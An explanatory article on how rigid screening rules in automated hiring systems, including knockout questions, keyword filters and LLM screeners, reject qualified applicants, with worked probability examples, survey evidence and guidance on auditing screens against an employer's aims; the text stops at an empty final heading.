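# Rigid screening rules in automated hiring: how they reject qualified people and how to audit them against the employer's aims

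## How hiring decisions are handed to software

Employers often receive far more job applications than their staff can read carefully, so they make a quick first cut and focus on the applications that remain. Software now makes much of that cut by applying screening rules. These are stated criteria, such as a degree, a licence or three years in a similar post, that decide whether an application goes forward. An employer's actual aim, such as good work over several years, can't be read off a form, so the employer uses the criteria as proxies, which are easily observed substitutes for what it cares about. When a proxy matches the aim poorly, applying it strictly turns away people who would have done the job well.

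Employers automate hiring largely because they receive so many applications. Recruiters process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, according to figures from the hiring-software company Ashby that Axios (2026) reported. Applicants' use of AI increases the number. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiters, some of whom described people using AI to apply for jobs they would once have ruled themselves out of. Recruiters respond by filtering more strictly, which gives applicants more reason to tailor their applications to the filter.

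### One application, from submission to interview

A hypothetical employer receives 1,000 applications for a job. Each one first enters an applicant tracking system, software that collects applications and moves them through the stages of hiring.

Software can reject an applicant because of a single answer on the application form. Knockout questions ask for a plain fact, usually with a yes or no answer, and each is tied to a knockout rule: a screening rule that rejects an applicant who fails it, whatever else is in the application. UK employers told the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that they use such "kill questions" to check the right to work and any qualification they consider a requirement, according to the ICO's *Key findings* (2026). The software rejects the applicant "without any manual review", according to *Auto-rejection rules and knockout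 questions*, a help page from the vendor Kula. Ashby's system runs the rules in the order in which the employer lists them, according to Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications*, and the employer can delay the rejection email by a chosen number of business days, so a rejection that arrives after three days is not evidence that somebody read the form. Kula's knockout rules run only on people who apply through the careers page, according to Kula's *Knockout questions*, so they do not screen a person with the same record whom a recruiter found and added by hand.

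If the application gets past the form, software parses the résumé to extract details such as job titles and skills. A keyword filter can then drop any résumé that lacks a required term, even if the applicant described the same skill in other words. In AI-assisted systems, the software usually then converts the résumé and the job description into a comparable form, typically lists of numbers, scores their similarity and ranks the applicants, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). A common measure is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The employer may also set a cut-off, and applicants who score below it may receive a rejection before a recruiter sees their application, as the ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment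 decisions* (2026) explains.

An LLM screener, a large language model that reads applications and scores, ranks or passes them, can replace the similarity score. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) compared six kinds of answer that employers can ask for, including a shortlist-or-reject verdict, a score from 0 to 100, and a checklist that marks each qualification present, absent or unclear. The verdict leaves the whole judgment to the model, whereas with the checklist a person or a fixed rule decides what follows. Unlike a knockout rule, a model may also pass an applicant who lacks required qualifications. When Roy and colleagues removed three of them from a software engineer's résumé, the model MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but still shortlisted the applicant every time.

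Having a person at the end of this sequence may change little. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* (2026) describes a hiring manager whose dashboard marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the greens, may review some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button, because the manager only rubber-stamped the score.

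A hiring agent is an AI system that carries out several of these steps itself and may also set the criteria. LinkedIn made one, Hiring Assistant, available globally in September 2025 (DeRose, 2025, *LinkedIn’s first agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year*). An AI agent running a shop has even hired its own staff.

### Rules, scores and where they come from

An applicant must pass every knockout rule. Personnel psychologists call a weighted score compensatory because it lets a strength offset a weakness. Suppose a screen rates experience and a work sample from 0 to 100 each. If the employer requires at least 60 on both, an applicant with 50 for experience and 90 for the work sample fails. If the employer instead weights experience at 0.4 and the work sample at 0.6, and sets a cut-off of 65, the same applicant scores 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74 and passes. An applicant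 with 60 on both measures would pass the two knockout rules but fail the weighted screen with a score of 60.

Real systems mix the two. In *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025) interviewed two recruiters and a developer at a recruitment company and mapped its matching tool step by step. The tool gives each candidate one score for similarity of meaning between résumé and job and another from fixed rules, then adds them with weights. It multiplies the total by a factor for the distance between the candidate's home and the employer, and passes on the candidates at the top of the list. A multiplier is harsher than another item in the sum because it reduces the credit for every strength. Since only the top of the list passes, the standard depends on who else applies, and the same résumé can pass one month and fail the next.

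A criterion's origin also affects how easily someone can check it. A manager who wrote "degree required" can explain why, or admit to copying the line from an old advertisement. A model trained on past hires has no written criterion to ask about. It has learned whatever set apart the people the employer used to choose, including old mistakes. The best-known example is a recruiting algorithm that Amazon launched in 2014. *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Pick Your Employees* (Walsh, 2019) reports that a year later the company saw that the tool was biased against women and quietly shut it down.

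An agent can also create screening criteria itself. According to Brandon Hall Group's *LinkedIn's Talent Solution*, LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant uses a job description to propose required and preferred qualifications, which the recruiter can refine, and then evaluates candidates against them. If the recruiter accepts the proposal without reading it, the agent applies criteria that nobody at the employer chose.

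### The chain of delegation

An employer that wants a result asks a hiring manager to fill a post. The manager describes the work to a recruiter, often without mentioning which requirements could be relaxed for the right person. The recruiter, who may never have done the job, turns the conversation into a job description and a set of checkable criteria. A vendor's software then converts the criteria into fields, weights and cut-offs, and may have no field for "or equivalent experience". At the end of the chain, a software agent works from the text it receives and guesses at whatever is missing.

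Brännström and colleagues interviewed recruiters who did not know that their matching tool ignored some of their instructions. When the client had supplied its own job description, the tool discarded the one the recruiter had typed in, including anything the recruiter had learned by talking to the client. The recruiters thought of the tool mainly as a way to search, while its developers thought of it mainly as a way to rank. The tool also listed candidates in order without showing scores, so a trivial gap between two candidates looked the same as a wide one. The evidence comes from three interviews at one company, but discarding a description is an ordinary kind of fault, and the recruiters could not have noticed it from the results.

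Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that employers choose and configure a hiring tool but cannot inspect its algorithms, while vendors design the algorithms but see little of how they perform for a particular employer. They give the example of a résumé parser that shows no bias when tested alone but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a certain ranking method and cut-off. They identify these gaps by reviewing research and regulation, and do not measure how often the gaps cause harm.

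Recruiters also use AI to help define the job itself. Those whom Surati and colleagues interviewed used it to draft the ideal profile, the job description, the interview questions and the rubric for judging the answers. One director said that after Google's Gemini had transcribed and organized the conversation with the hiring manager, "we don't have to do too much beyond that". Another recruiter saw no need to double-check whom her filter had removed. A third said she moved the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved on to interview "almost blindly", but was still in control because the bot did only what she told it to do. Nearly all of the recruiters felt the decisions were theirs. The researchers interviewed only people who already used generative AI in hiring, so their findings illustrate how recruiters can lose control of decisions but can't be used to estimate how many firms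 this has happened in.

### Two kinds of error

A screen sorts people before anyone knows how they would have worked out, and it can be wrong in two ways.

| | Would have done the job well | Would not have done the job well |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen passes the applicant** | Correct pass | False acceptance |
| **Screen rejects the applicant** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

Employers find out about false acceptances because they interview the applicants who pass and hire some of them. A poor choice becomes apparent in the interview or, later, in an outcome measure, which is the recorded result, such as output or retention, by which the employer judges a hire. The employer has no such results for rejected applicants, so it can't tell false rejections from correct ones in its records.

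Managers see the bad hires that a screen lets through but not the good applicants it rejects, so they tend to ask for stricter screens rather than looser ones. Software trained on records of past hires has the same gap in its data, because those records don't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

Many employers suspect that they lose people this way. In *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US human resources (HR) staff by MyPerfectResume, which sells a résumé builder, 47% said AI may have filtered out candidates they would have advanced. This figure measures only suspicion, because the respondents would have had to read the rejected applications to know. Even that would have shown them only whom they would have interviewed, not who would have done the job well.

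### How widely employers use these tools

The most sober figures for the United States come from SHRM, the association of HR professionals, which surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. AI was in use in the HR function at 39% of respondents' organizations, and 27% used it in recruiting. Size made a large difference: 60% of employers with at least 5,000 staff used AI somewhere in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. (The report gives its sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.)

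Surveys of hiring managers produce much higher numbers. The résumé-builder company Resume Genius polled 1,000 of them, and 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, according to Bramwell's (2026) summary of the report, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. Another poll by the company in June 2026 put the figure at 87%. Numbers from hiring managers may be higher partly because a manager who pastes résumés into a chatbot answers yes even if the HR department has adopted no AI tools.

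None of these totals separates software that puts applicants in order from software that turns them away. Some surveys asked about that directly.

| Survey | Respondents | Ranking or screening | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bramwell, March 2026 | 1,000 US hiring managers | 32%: AI recommends or ranks, humans make all final decisions | 19%: AI screens out some applicants by human-set rules; 6%: AI advances or rejects with limited human review |
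| Resume Genius, June 2026 | 1,000 US hiring managers and team members | 58%: AI screens résumés; 44%: AI matches candidates to jobs | No figure |
| MyPerfectResume, March 2026 | 1,000 US HR staff | No separate figure | 65%: AI rejects applicants before a person sees them |
| Zinc, cited by the ICO | 1,000 UK HR and talent staff | No figure | 37%: rejections entirely automated |

The percentages in Bramwell's account, plus the 22% of managers who use AI only for administration, add up to the 79% who use it at all, so each manager seems to have chosen only one answer. If so, a quarter of the managers work for employers whose AI can reject applicants by rule or with little review. MyPerfectResume used the same polling service and a sample of the same size, but its figure is more than twice as high.

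Differences in who answered probably explain some of the gap. HR staff configure the filters, while hiring managers see the applicants who pass and, as the Stanford researcher Adina Sterling told Walsh, may have no idea how many filters those applicants went through. Employers also misdescribe their own practice. Most of those that spoke to the ICO regarded their tools as decision support, but the regulator saw evidence that they were using them to make decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on over 30 employers who volunteered to talk, so it cannot establish a national rate, but it gives reason to think a quarter is too low. There is also reason to doubt the 65%, because a company that sells résumé help gains when job seekers fear the filter, and respondents may have counted an ordinary knockout question as AI.

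The share of employers that let software reject people does not measure the share of applicants whom software rejects. Allen (2026), in *AI is not the enemy of job searches*, notes that critics have found no credible research behind the popular claim that software rejects 75% of applicants. Allen prefers the 2021 *Hidden Workers* study by Harvard Business School and Accenture, which counted people whom common hiring practices screen out. Even among MyPerfectResume's respondents, only 14% said that AI rejects more than half of their applicants.

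## How rigid rules lose qualified candidates

A screen does harm when it rejects qualified people, so a high rejection rate alone does not show that it works badly. If only 200 of 1,000 applicants could do a job, a perfect screen would reject the other 800. Fixed rules cause false rejections partly because software applies them every time, while a recruiter who reads a whole application can notice that a rule makes no sense for that person and waive it. Allen writes that software turns a bad proxy into "a brick wall" once an employer makes it a rule.

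### Proxies that fit poorly

An employer that wants diligent staff may require a degree. Finishing one takes persistence, but so does completing an apprenticeship or holding a warehouse job for six years while raising children. The requirement rejects applicants who did those things but have no degree, even though it accepts graduates who barely passed. Fuller, Raman and colleagues found in *Hidden Workers* that most recruiting systems rely on proxies like this for skills and work ethic. Their earlier research found that some employers had started requiring a four-year degree for jobs whose current holders had none, so those employers would reject many of their own staff who reapplied.

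A gap in employment is another common proxy. Employers tend to believe that people with recent experience have better skills, so some filter out anyone with a gap of more than six months. The software records the length of the gap but not its cause, which may have been a difficult pregnancy, a sick husband or a military family's move to a new base.

About 28% of the employers surveyed in a study led by Harvard professor Joseph Fuller used hiring software to filter candidates for middle-skills jobs (roughly, those that need training but no degree) on employment gaps. Some 63% of employers had the software, and 94% of those used it to rank or filter candidates for these jobs. Only that group was asked about gaps, and 48% of them filtered on gaps (0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48 ≈ 0.28). Fuller gave a higher figure than the survey supports in the Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? ‘Hidden’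 workforce* (2021), where he said that half of US companies have such a filter. The US share may be higher than 28%, because more employers there have the software.

### Different words for the same skill

Fuller told the Harvard Gazette that veterans often fail keyword rules because they describe their skills in terms that civilian employers don't search for. A sergeant who ran a supply depot may not list "inventory management" on a résumé.

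Sometimes an employer screens for the wrong term. *Recruiters stalk a certain kind of engineer* (Peck, 2021) relays a case from the Wall Street Journal in which software rejected nurses whose résumés did not mention "computer programming". The job required only data entry, so qualified nurses had no reason to list programming.

Software can also misread a résumé before any rule runs. CIO's *Five insider secrets for beating applicant tracking systems* describes a test in which the research firm Bersin & Associates wrote a perfect résumé for a clinical scientist's job and submitted it to a system made by Taleo, then a leading vendor. The software left out one of the candidate's past jobs because the date came before the employer's name, and it missed several degrees. The résumé got a relevance score of 43%. Parsers have improved in the more than ten years since the test, but a rule can still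 check only what the parser extracts.

The most widely shared story about a wrong keyword is an unverified Reddit post from September 2024, reported in Business Today's *HR team fired after Manager's own CV gets auto-rejected by faulty system* (2024) and reprinted by the recruiting trade site ERE. A manager, who was a technical lead, was replying to a job seeker who had complained of an instant rejection. He wrote that HR had failed for three months to find a single candidate for his team, and that whenever he asked about progress, HR told him some candidates had failed the first screening. He said he then sent in his own CV under a false name, and the system rejected it automatically. His team needed developers who knew Angular, a web application framework, but HR had set the filter to require AngularJS, a different framework with a similar name. He wrote that management then fired half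 of the HR department.

The post is anonymous and names no company. In a comment since deleted, somebody claiming to be the recruiter replied that the wrong keyword was deliberate because the manager had become "impossible to deal with". The manager's post referred to half the department, but Business Today changed this to an entire HR team. Islam (2026) was still retelling the story in December 2026, in *The Technological Rejection*, with the qualifier "reportedly". The mistake is easy to make, whether or not it happened at this company. If the story is true, one application from somebody known to be suitable revealed the wrong keyword after three months of questions to HR had failed to do so.

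### Sharp lines through gradual qualities

A minimum-experience rule turns a gradual difference between applicants into a pass or a fail. If an employer requires three years in a similar post, an applicant with 36 months passes and one with 35 months fails, though a manager would be unlikely to notice any difference in their work. The rule treats the applicant with 35 months the same as someone who has never done the job.

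Setting a separate minimum for each quality makes this worse, because an applicant can be rejected for falling just short of any one of them. An article from SHRM quotes a speaker who described software that some US cities and counties used to deny interviews to anyone who scored too low in particular areas. The software also ranked people who had worked for a city or county above people who had been to law school or studied abroad. The speaker thought the agencies were losing strong candidates, but the article gives no figures for how either group would have performed.

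A fixed cut-off does the most damage when scores are unstable. For *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. If the cut-off is 65 and a CV scores 63 on one attempt and 67 on the next, whether the applicant passes depends on which attempt counts.

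### Requirements that outlive their reasons

Employers rarely write a job posting from scratch. For middle-skills jobs, 72% of the employers that Fuller and colleagues surveyed reused the existing posting or changed it slightly, and only 8% wrote a new one. They took more care over high-skills jobs, where 38% reused or slightly changed the posting and 25% wrote a new one. Only about a third consulted the hiring manager or people already doing the work. Revisions tend to add requirements without removing old ones.

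Peck repeats an example Fuller gave the Wall Street Journal of hiring systems that ignored retail clerks without "floor-buffing" experience. Presumably some shop once had a reason to mention it. In a long job posting, the requirement does little harm because a recruiter can overlook it. As a knockout rule, it rejects every applicant without that experience, including those who would be good at selling clothes.

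Employers' hiring decisions suggest that many of their requirements are unnecessary. In the survey, 47% of executives estimated that half or fewer of their middle-skills hires in the previous three years had met every requirement in the posting. If those companies had enforced every requirement as a knockout rule, they would have rejected at least half of those hires.

Other requirements made sense when they were written but became outdated when the work changed. Fuller and colleagues describe how machinists once ran numerically controlled machines on the factory floor, whereas today's machines need far less attention, and factories are short of people to program and maintain them. A factory that still requires five years as a machine operator may reject a programmer who could do the current job. If it adds a programming requirement and keeps the old rule, it will reject both experienced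 machinists who can't program and programmers who haven't spent five years as operators.

### Applicants who write to the filter

A keyword helps an employer only as long as people who have the skill use the word more often than people who don't. Applicants soon learn which words count. IT World Canada's *Recruiting software* reports that early keyword systems rejected qualified people who didn't know such systems existed, while applicants who understood the technology learned to game it. Jon Ciampi, who ran the job-search company Preptel, said in CIO that a résumé of three or four pages could rank higher because it had room for more keywords.

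Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and that a keyword rule at first passes 85% of the qualified applicants and 60% of the others. This leaves 170 qualified applicants and 480 others, so the qualified share rises from 20% to 26%. If advice about the keyword spreads until 95% of both groups pass, 190 qualified applicants and 760 others remain, and the share returns to 20%. If instead only the unqualified applicants study the filter, so that 95% of them pass against 85% of the qualified, the share falls to 18%. That is worse than picking applicants at random, and the rule still rejects 30 qualified applicants.

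With AI, any applicant can now write a CV to suit a screening filter in seconds. In the Privacy International tests, generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions left out obvious information. Those platforms were rewarding a style of writing, which put people who described their work in their own words at a disadvantage.

### Six rules in a row

A single rule that passes 85% of qualified applicants seems tolerable. The damage grows when an employer uses several. The hypothetical employer with 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom could do the job well, has six knockout rules, and each passes 85% of the qualified and 60% of the rest. If the rules are independent, meaning that passing one has no bearing on an applicant's chance of passing another, the pass rates multiply:

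- Qualified: 200 × 0.85⁶ = 200 × 0.377 ≈ 75
- Others: 800 × 0.60⁶ = 800 × 0.0467 ≈ 37

| Rules applied | Qualified applicants left | Others left | Qualified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 1 | 170 | 480 | 26% |
| 2 | 145 | 288 | 33% |
| 3 | 123 | 173 | 42% |
| 4 | 104 | 104 | 50% |
| 5 | 89 | 62 | 59% |
| 6 | 75 | 37 | 67% |

The screen passes 112 applicants and rejects 888, including 125 who were qualified, which is more than three-fifths of all the qualified applicants. The employer sees only the 112 and has reason to be pleased, because two in three of them can do the job, compared with one in five of all applicants.

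Qualified applicants make up a larger share of the people rejected by later rules. The first rule rejects about eleven unqualified applicants for every qualified one. The sixth rejects only about two for every qualified one, because the earlier rules have already removed most of the unqualified applicants.

Most of the 125 qualified applicants who are rejected fail only one of the six rules. The chance that a qualified applicant fails exactly one is 6 × 0.15 × 0.85⁵, or 40%, which makes 80 people. In addition, 149 unqualified applicants fail exactly one. Of these 229 "near misses", 35% are qualified, a higher proportion than in the original pool.

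An employer with one vacancy may not mind, because 75 good applicants remain. The loss then falls mainly on the people it rejected. But if the rules are unrelated to how good a qualified applicant is, the best person in the pool has only a 38% chance of getting through. Employers with few applicants are more likely to lose every qualified candidate. If 20 people apply and 4 are qualified, the six rules reject all four about 15% of the time.

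In practice, rules are seldom independent. Someone who has worked without a break is more likely to have both the required years and no gap, and a graduate may be more likely to use the vocabulary of the posting. When rules overlap like this, a qualified applicant who passes the first has a better than 85% chance of passing the second. Fewer qualified applicants are rejected overall because the same people tend to fail several rules. If the six rules are three pairs of duplicates, 200 × 0.85³, or 123, qualified applicants pass and the employer loses 77. If all six rules test the same thing, it loses only 30. Overlap also lets more unqualified applicants through, with 173 passing in the first case and 480 in the second.

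Rules can also favor different applicants, as in the factory that wants both long experience on old machines and skill in programming new ones. At the extreme, no qualified applicant fails more than one rule, so each of the six rejects a different 15% and only 20 of the 200 are left. Six rules that each pass 85% of qualified applicants can therefore leave anywhere from 20 to 170 of them. An employer that checks its rules one at a time can't work out how many qualified applicants the whole set rejects.

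### What employers said in the Hidden Workers study

The *Hidden Workers* figures come from two online surveys that Fuller and colleagues ran in 2020. In January and February they surveyed 2,275 executives, roughly 760 each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, at companies with at least 50 employees. In May and June they surveyed 8,720 workers in the same countries. Of these, 4,250 were "hidden workers", people who were out of work or wanted more hours, and 4,470 had been hidden workers but had since found full-time work. The pandemic had begun by then, so the researchers told workers to answer about the time before it.

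*Hidden Workers: Untapped Talent* asked executives whether their hiring system filtered out people who "could successfully perform the job" but did not fit the exact criteria in the job description. For high-skills jobs, 88% said yes, and for middle-skills jobs, 94% did. Asked a similar question about employers in general, 92% of high-skills workers and 87% of middle-skills workers said yes.

Only executives whose companies used recruitment management software answered the question, so the 88% is a share of about 1,430 people rather than all 2,275. A "yes" meant "sometimes", "often" or "always". For high-skills jobs, about a third of the executives chose "often", and a little over a quarter chose each of the other two.

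Like MyPerfectResume's survey, this one counts the respondents who suspect mistakes and does not measure how often screens make them. Its results can't be used to estimate the size of the loss, because an executive who knew of the errors would say yes whether the software wrongly rejected one applicant a year or, like the hypothetical employer's, 125 of 200 qualified applicants. The respondents were chief executives and senior HR staff, few of whom are likely to read rejected applications. Their answers still deserve some weight because they were criticizing their own companies' systems.

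The evidence that hidden workers perform well has a similar weakness. Fuller told the Harvard Gazette that companies with established programmes find these workers more productive and more likely to stay. About 60% of executives at companies that had hired more than 40 of them in the past year rated them above other hires on measures such as productivity and attendance. But companies with bad experiences had probably stopped hiring such workers, so that figure would exclude their ratings. Around a third of executives at companies that had hired none in the past year also rated them above other staff, presumably with little recent experience to go on.

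Fuller and colleagues produced the study's most quoted number, an estimate of 27 million hidden workers in the United States, by modelling government employment data. They did not count rejected applications, although Allen and Peck both present hidden workers as people whom employers screen out. The total of 27.4 million includes 17.2 million part-time workers who could or would like to work full time, 9.0 million people outside the workforce, and only 1.2 million long-term unemployed people who were looking for a job. About 5.8 million of the total are included only under a hypothetical scenario that removes the effects of gender, family income, disability and caring duties on people's chances of moving into full-time work.

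Journalists covering the study blamed the software, but another writer at ERE objected that employers choose the filters and know what they do. Only about 5% of the employers said that their systems never excluded good people, and the writer asked why the rest kept the same settings. Fuller had offered one explanation to the Harvard Gazette, which was that companies reward recruiters for filling posts quickly and cheaply, not for whether the new employee becomes productive, stays or gets promoted. Recruiters therefore have little to gain from questioning a rule that leaves them fewer applications to review.

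Google DeepMind is encouraging applicants to fill in a special form alongside their application, to avoid the risk that the company's own AI systems will screen them out, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s AI Team Tells Job Seekers Its HR Filters Are Unreliable* (2026). The company presumably considers the problem serious enough to work around, and that is stronger evidence of concern than a survey answer.

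### The claim that software rejects 75% of résumés

In *your job application was rejected by a human, not a computer*, Assaf (2020) looked for the source of the 75% figure after hearing a speaker repeat it. The speaker had cited the résumé service TopResume, which cited a Forbes article that gave no source. Other pages, including one from CNBC, credited Preptel, the company that sold job seekers help getting past the software. Preptel went out of business in August 2013, and Assaf could not find the study behind the figure.

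CIO, one of the early outlets to print the 75% figure, attributed it to Preptel and followed it with five résumé-formatting tips from the company's chief executive. Fortune's *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* (2014) told a reader that the number "probably came from" a Preptel study and passed on four of the company's tips, a year after Preptel had closed. A press release in RecruitingDaily's *How to Beat the Automated Resume Screening System and Get Hired* (2012) quotes Preptel's founder, Ciampi, as putting the average applicant's chance of a "hit" from computer selection at 4 to 5 percent. If a hit means getting through, that implies a rejection rate of about 95%, well above the 75% figure.

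Vendors such as Ashby and Kula document functions that reject applicants automatically, so people who debunk the claim sometimes go too far. Assaf concludes that the software ranks applicants and a human always does the rejecting. Williams (2025), in *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth*, reports a similar conclusion from interviews with 25 US recruiters by Enhancv, which sells a résumé builder. Twenty-five recruiters can describe how they work but can't establish a national rate.

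The dispute over whether software rejects applicants is partly about what counts as a rejection. Jay Miller, a recruiter whom ERE quotes, calls the claim that it does a "Zombie Lie" and says one of three things really happens: a person reads the résumé and rejects it, a knockout question disqualifies the applicant, or a person rejects the résumé without looking at it. Most applicants would say the software had rejected them in the second case, and many would say the same of the third if a low score was the reason. The job board College Recruiter (2026) argues that software has rejected an applicant it scores as a 62% match, behind others at 95%, if nobody reads that far down the list. The ICO took much the same view of the manager who clicked through the red-rated applicants.

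Employers' estimates do not settle the number either. In the survey by Fuller and colleagues, 78% of executives guessed that filtering eliminated at least half of middle-skills candidates, compared with 14% in MyPerfectResume's survey, but the first group was answering about filters of any kind and the second about AI. The true share also varies with how many rules an employer sets and who applies. The hypothetical employer would reject 57% of its 1,000 applicants with two of its six rules, and it rejects 89% with all six.

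## Stating what the employer wants from a hire

We can say that the hypothetical employer loses 125 qualified applicants only because the example stipulates which 200 are qualified. A real employer has to decide what "qualified" means. If an auditor takes the definition from a job posting that requires a degree, the auditor will find nothing wrong with software that rejects everyone without one. The audit therefore needs a statement of the employer's aim that leaves out the screening criteria.

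### From the job to the results wanted

The usual starting point is a job analysis, a study of what people in a job do and what they need to do it. US federal agencies must base their hiring on one. The eCFR's *§ 300.103 Basic requirements* requires it to identify the job's duties, the knowledge, skills and abilities those duties require, and the factors that matter in evaluating candidates. In July 2026 the government's personnel office (OPM, 2026) removed an older set of selection guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement for a job analysis.

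Under OPM's checklist, the analyst first collects position descriptions and performance standards, then talks to people who know the job well, and then drafts lists of the job's tasks and the competencies (skills and other qualities) it requires. Those experts then rate the importance of each task and competency. On OPM's worksheet, they also rate when a new hire needs each competency and how well it separates superior employees from barely acceptable ones. Under common rules given in USA Staffing's *Sample Job Analysis Worksheets*, a competency counts as important if its average rating is at least 3 out of 5, and as needed at entry if at least half of the experts say that new hires must already have it because training will not supply it.

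A skill can rate highly on one scale and low on another. In a call centre, knowing the company's products is important, but new staff learn them in their first weeks. Reading is important and needed on the first day, but it hardly separates the best staff from the worst because nearly all of them read well enough. Staying calm with an angry caller may rate highly on every scale.

Doing this properly takes time. The US Digital Service's *Job analysis workshop* describes a process that brings together an HR specialist, a hiring manager and experts in the work for two and a half to three days. They leave with agreed duties and proficiency levels, two written assessments, and decisions on details like how recent an applicant's experience must be. That much time is easier to justify for a job the employer fills every month than for a single vacancy. A smaller employer can skip the ratings. According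 to OPM's *When conducting a job analysis do I have to collect ratings*, an agency needs only some evidence of what is important.

A job analysis lists tasks and skills, but the employer still has to translate these into the results it wants. It can start by asking what it would notice two years after a successful hire. For the call centre, "answers customer calls" might become "within three months, settles most callers' problems in one call, without promising refunds the company does not owe, and stays for at least two years". The employer should also state which result matters more when they conflict. If it would rather have a brilliant agent for one year than an average one for four, an auditor who counts only how long people stay will misjudge the screen.

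### Choosing outcome measures

The auditor needs outcome measures to test a screen against that statement. The psychologist Nancy Tippins, in an account published by the National Academies, treats developing these measures as a separate step before validating a test. An employer that skips this step tends to use whatever measures it already has on file, but the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) advises against choosing a measure for convenience.

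Outcome measures are themselves proxies. Each one misses part of what the employer wants, and each is affected by things unrelated to the employee's work, a problem psychologists call contamination. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the professional society for workplace psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions. The rating may reflect the score as much as the decisions, so an auditor who compares test scores with ratings could conclude that the test predicts performance even if it doesn't.

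| Outcome measure | What it misses | What contaminates it |
|---|---|---|
| Output, such as calls settled per week | Quality, help given to colleagues, work that nobody counts | Shift, equipment, the difficulty of the cases assigned |
| Supervisor ratings | Work the supervisor does not see | Personal liking, differences in how generously supervisors rate, knowledge of the screening score |
| Retention | How well people work while they stay | Pay, commuting distance, a bad manager, layoffs, other jobs nearby |
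| Promotion | Good work by people who stay in the job they were hired for | The number of openings, promotion rules that repeat a screening rule |

Promotion is the riskiest measure for auditing a screen. If a company promotes only graduates, its records will show that graduates rise further, and the degree requirement will seem justified even if everyone works equally well. Retention is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but a poor worker who stays for ten years counts as a success. Output depends least on opinion, but comparisons are fair only between people who do similar work, so the auditor should compare night staff with other night staff. Ratings are the broadest measure, and they are more useful if supervisors rate specific pieces of work and don't know how the employee scored in the screen.

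For most jobs, it is reasonable to use output together with ratings from raters who haven't seen the score, and to record retention separately. The employer should choose its measures before it looks at any results. Otherwise, whoever is responsible for the screen can try all four measures and report the one that makes the screen look best.

Only 20% of organizations in SHRM's 2026 benchmarking survey measured the quality of their hires. The share rose from 23% in 2017 to 27% in 2022, then fell to 20% in 2025, according to SHRM's *2025 Recruiting Executives Benchmarking* (2025). Many of the other employers already hold appraisal scores and leaving dates but use them only to manage staff. They may need little new data for a first audit.

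### What recruiters and managers are rewarded for

The people who set a screen may have a different aim from the employer's. Fuller's complaint that companies reward recruiters for filling posts quickly and cheaply is consistent with how the industry measures hiring. One standard measure, time-to-fill, runs from the day the employer opens a vacancy to the day a candidate accepts the offer, so it doesn't reflect whether the new employee excels or leaves after a month. In SHRM's 2026 figures, the median for nonexecutive jobs fell from 44 days to 39, which SHRM lists as an improvement.

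Workload also encourages strict rules. The median recruiter in that survey handled 25 vacancies a year, up from 20, and at employers with at least 5,000 staff the figure rose from 60 to 100. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026), which draws on the hiring-software company's own customers, reports 194 applications per hire. At that rate, a recruiter who made 100 hires a year would receive about 19,000 applications, or roughly 75 every working day. The vacancy and application figures come from different samples, so this estimate is only a rough guide to how much reading a strict rule can save.

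The management scholar Steven Kerr described this kind of mismatch in a 1975 paper. In an updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) observed that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward professors for publishing. In Kerr's medical example, which is closer to hiring, a doctor can treat a healthy person as sick or send a sick person home as healthy. Sending a sick person home can lead to a lawsuit, while treating a healthy person often brings in fees, so doctors lean towards treatment. Recruiters face a similar imbalance, because hiring managers can complain only about the candidates they meet.

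An employer that pays recruiters for the quality of their hires also needs to let them change the screening rules and tell them how past hires turned out, or they can't improve the screen. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) warns against relying on incentive pay alone, arguing that later writers reduced Kerr's point to it and neglected the other ways companies influence behavior.

Outside recruiters have a further reason to pass over good applicants. Cowgill and Perkowski (2020) point out in *Delegation in Hiring* that recruiters need candidates who will accept an offer as well as ones the client will want. Their experiment randomly varied both the applicants and the employers that recruiters were matching. It suggested that candidates largely agree about which employers they prefer, whereas employers differ more in whom they hire. A recruiter can therefore make a fair guess at who will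 turn a client down, and may leave out an excellent applicant who seems likely to go elsewhere. This saves everyone time if the recruiter is right, but otherwise the employer never learns that the applicant was interested.

A hiring manager's interests can differ from the company's. A manager who must train a new employee loses time in the first few months, while the company gets most of the benefit later, perhaps after the manager has moved on. A rule such as "must have used our exact software" may therefore suit the manager but serve the company poorly. The auditor should ask who requested each rule and what that person's performance review measures.

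### How much to let a manager decide

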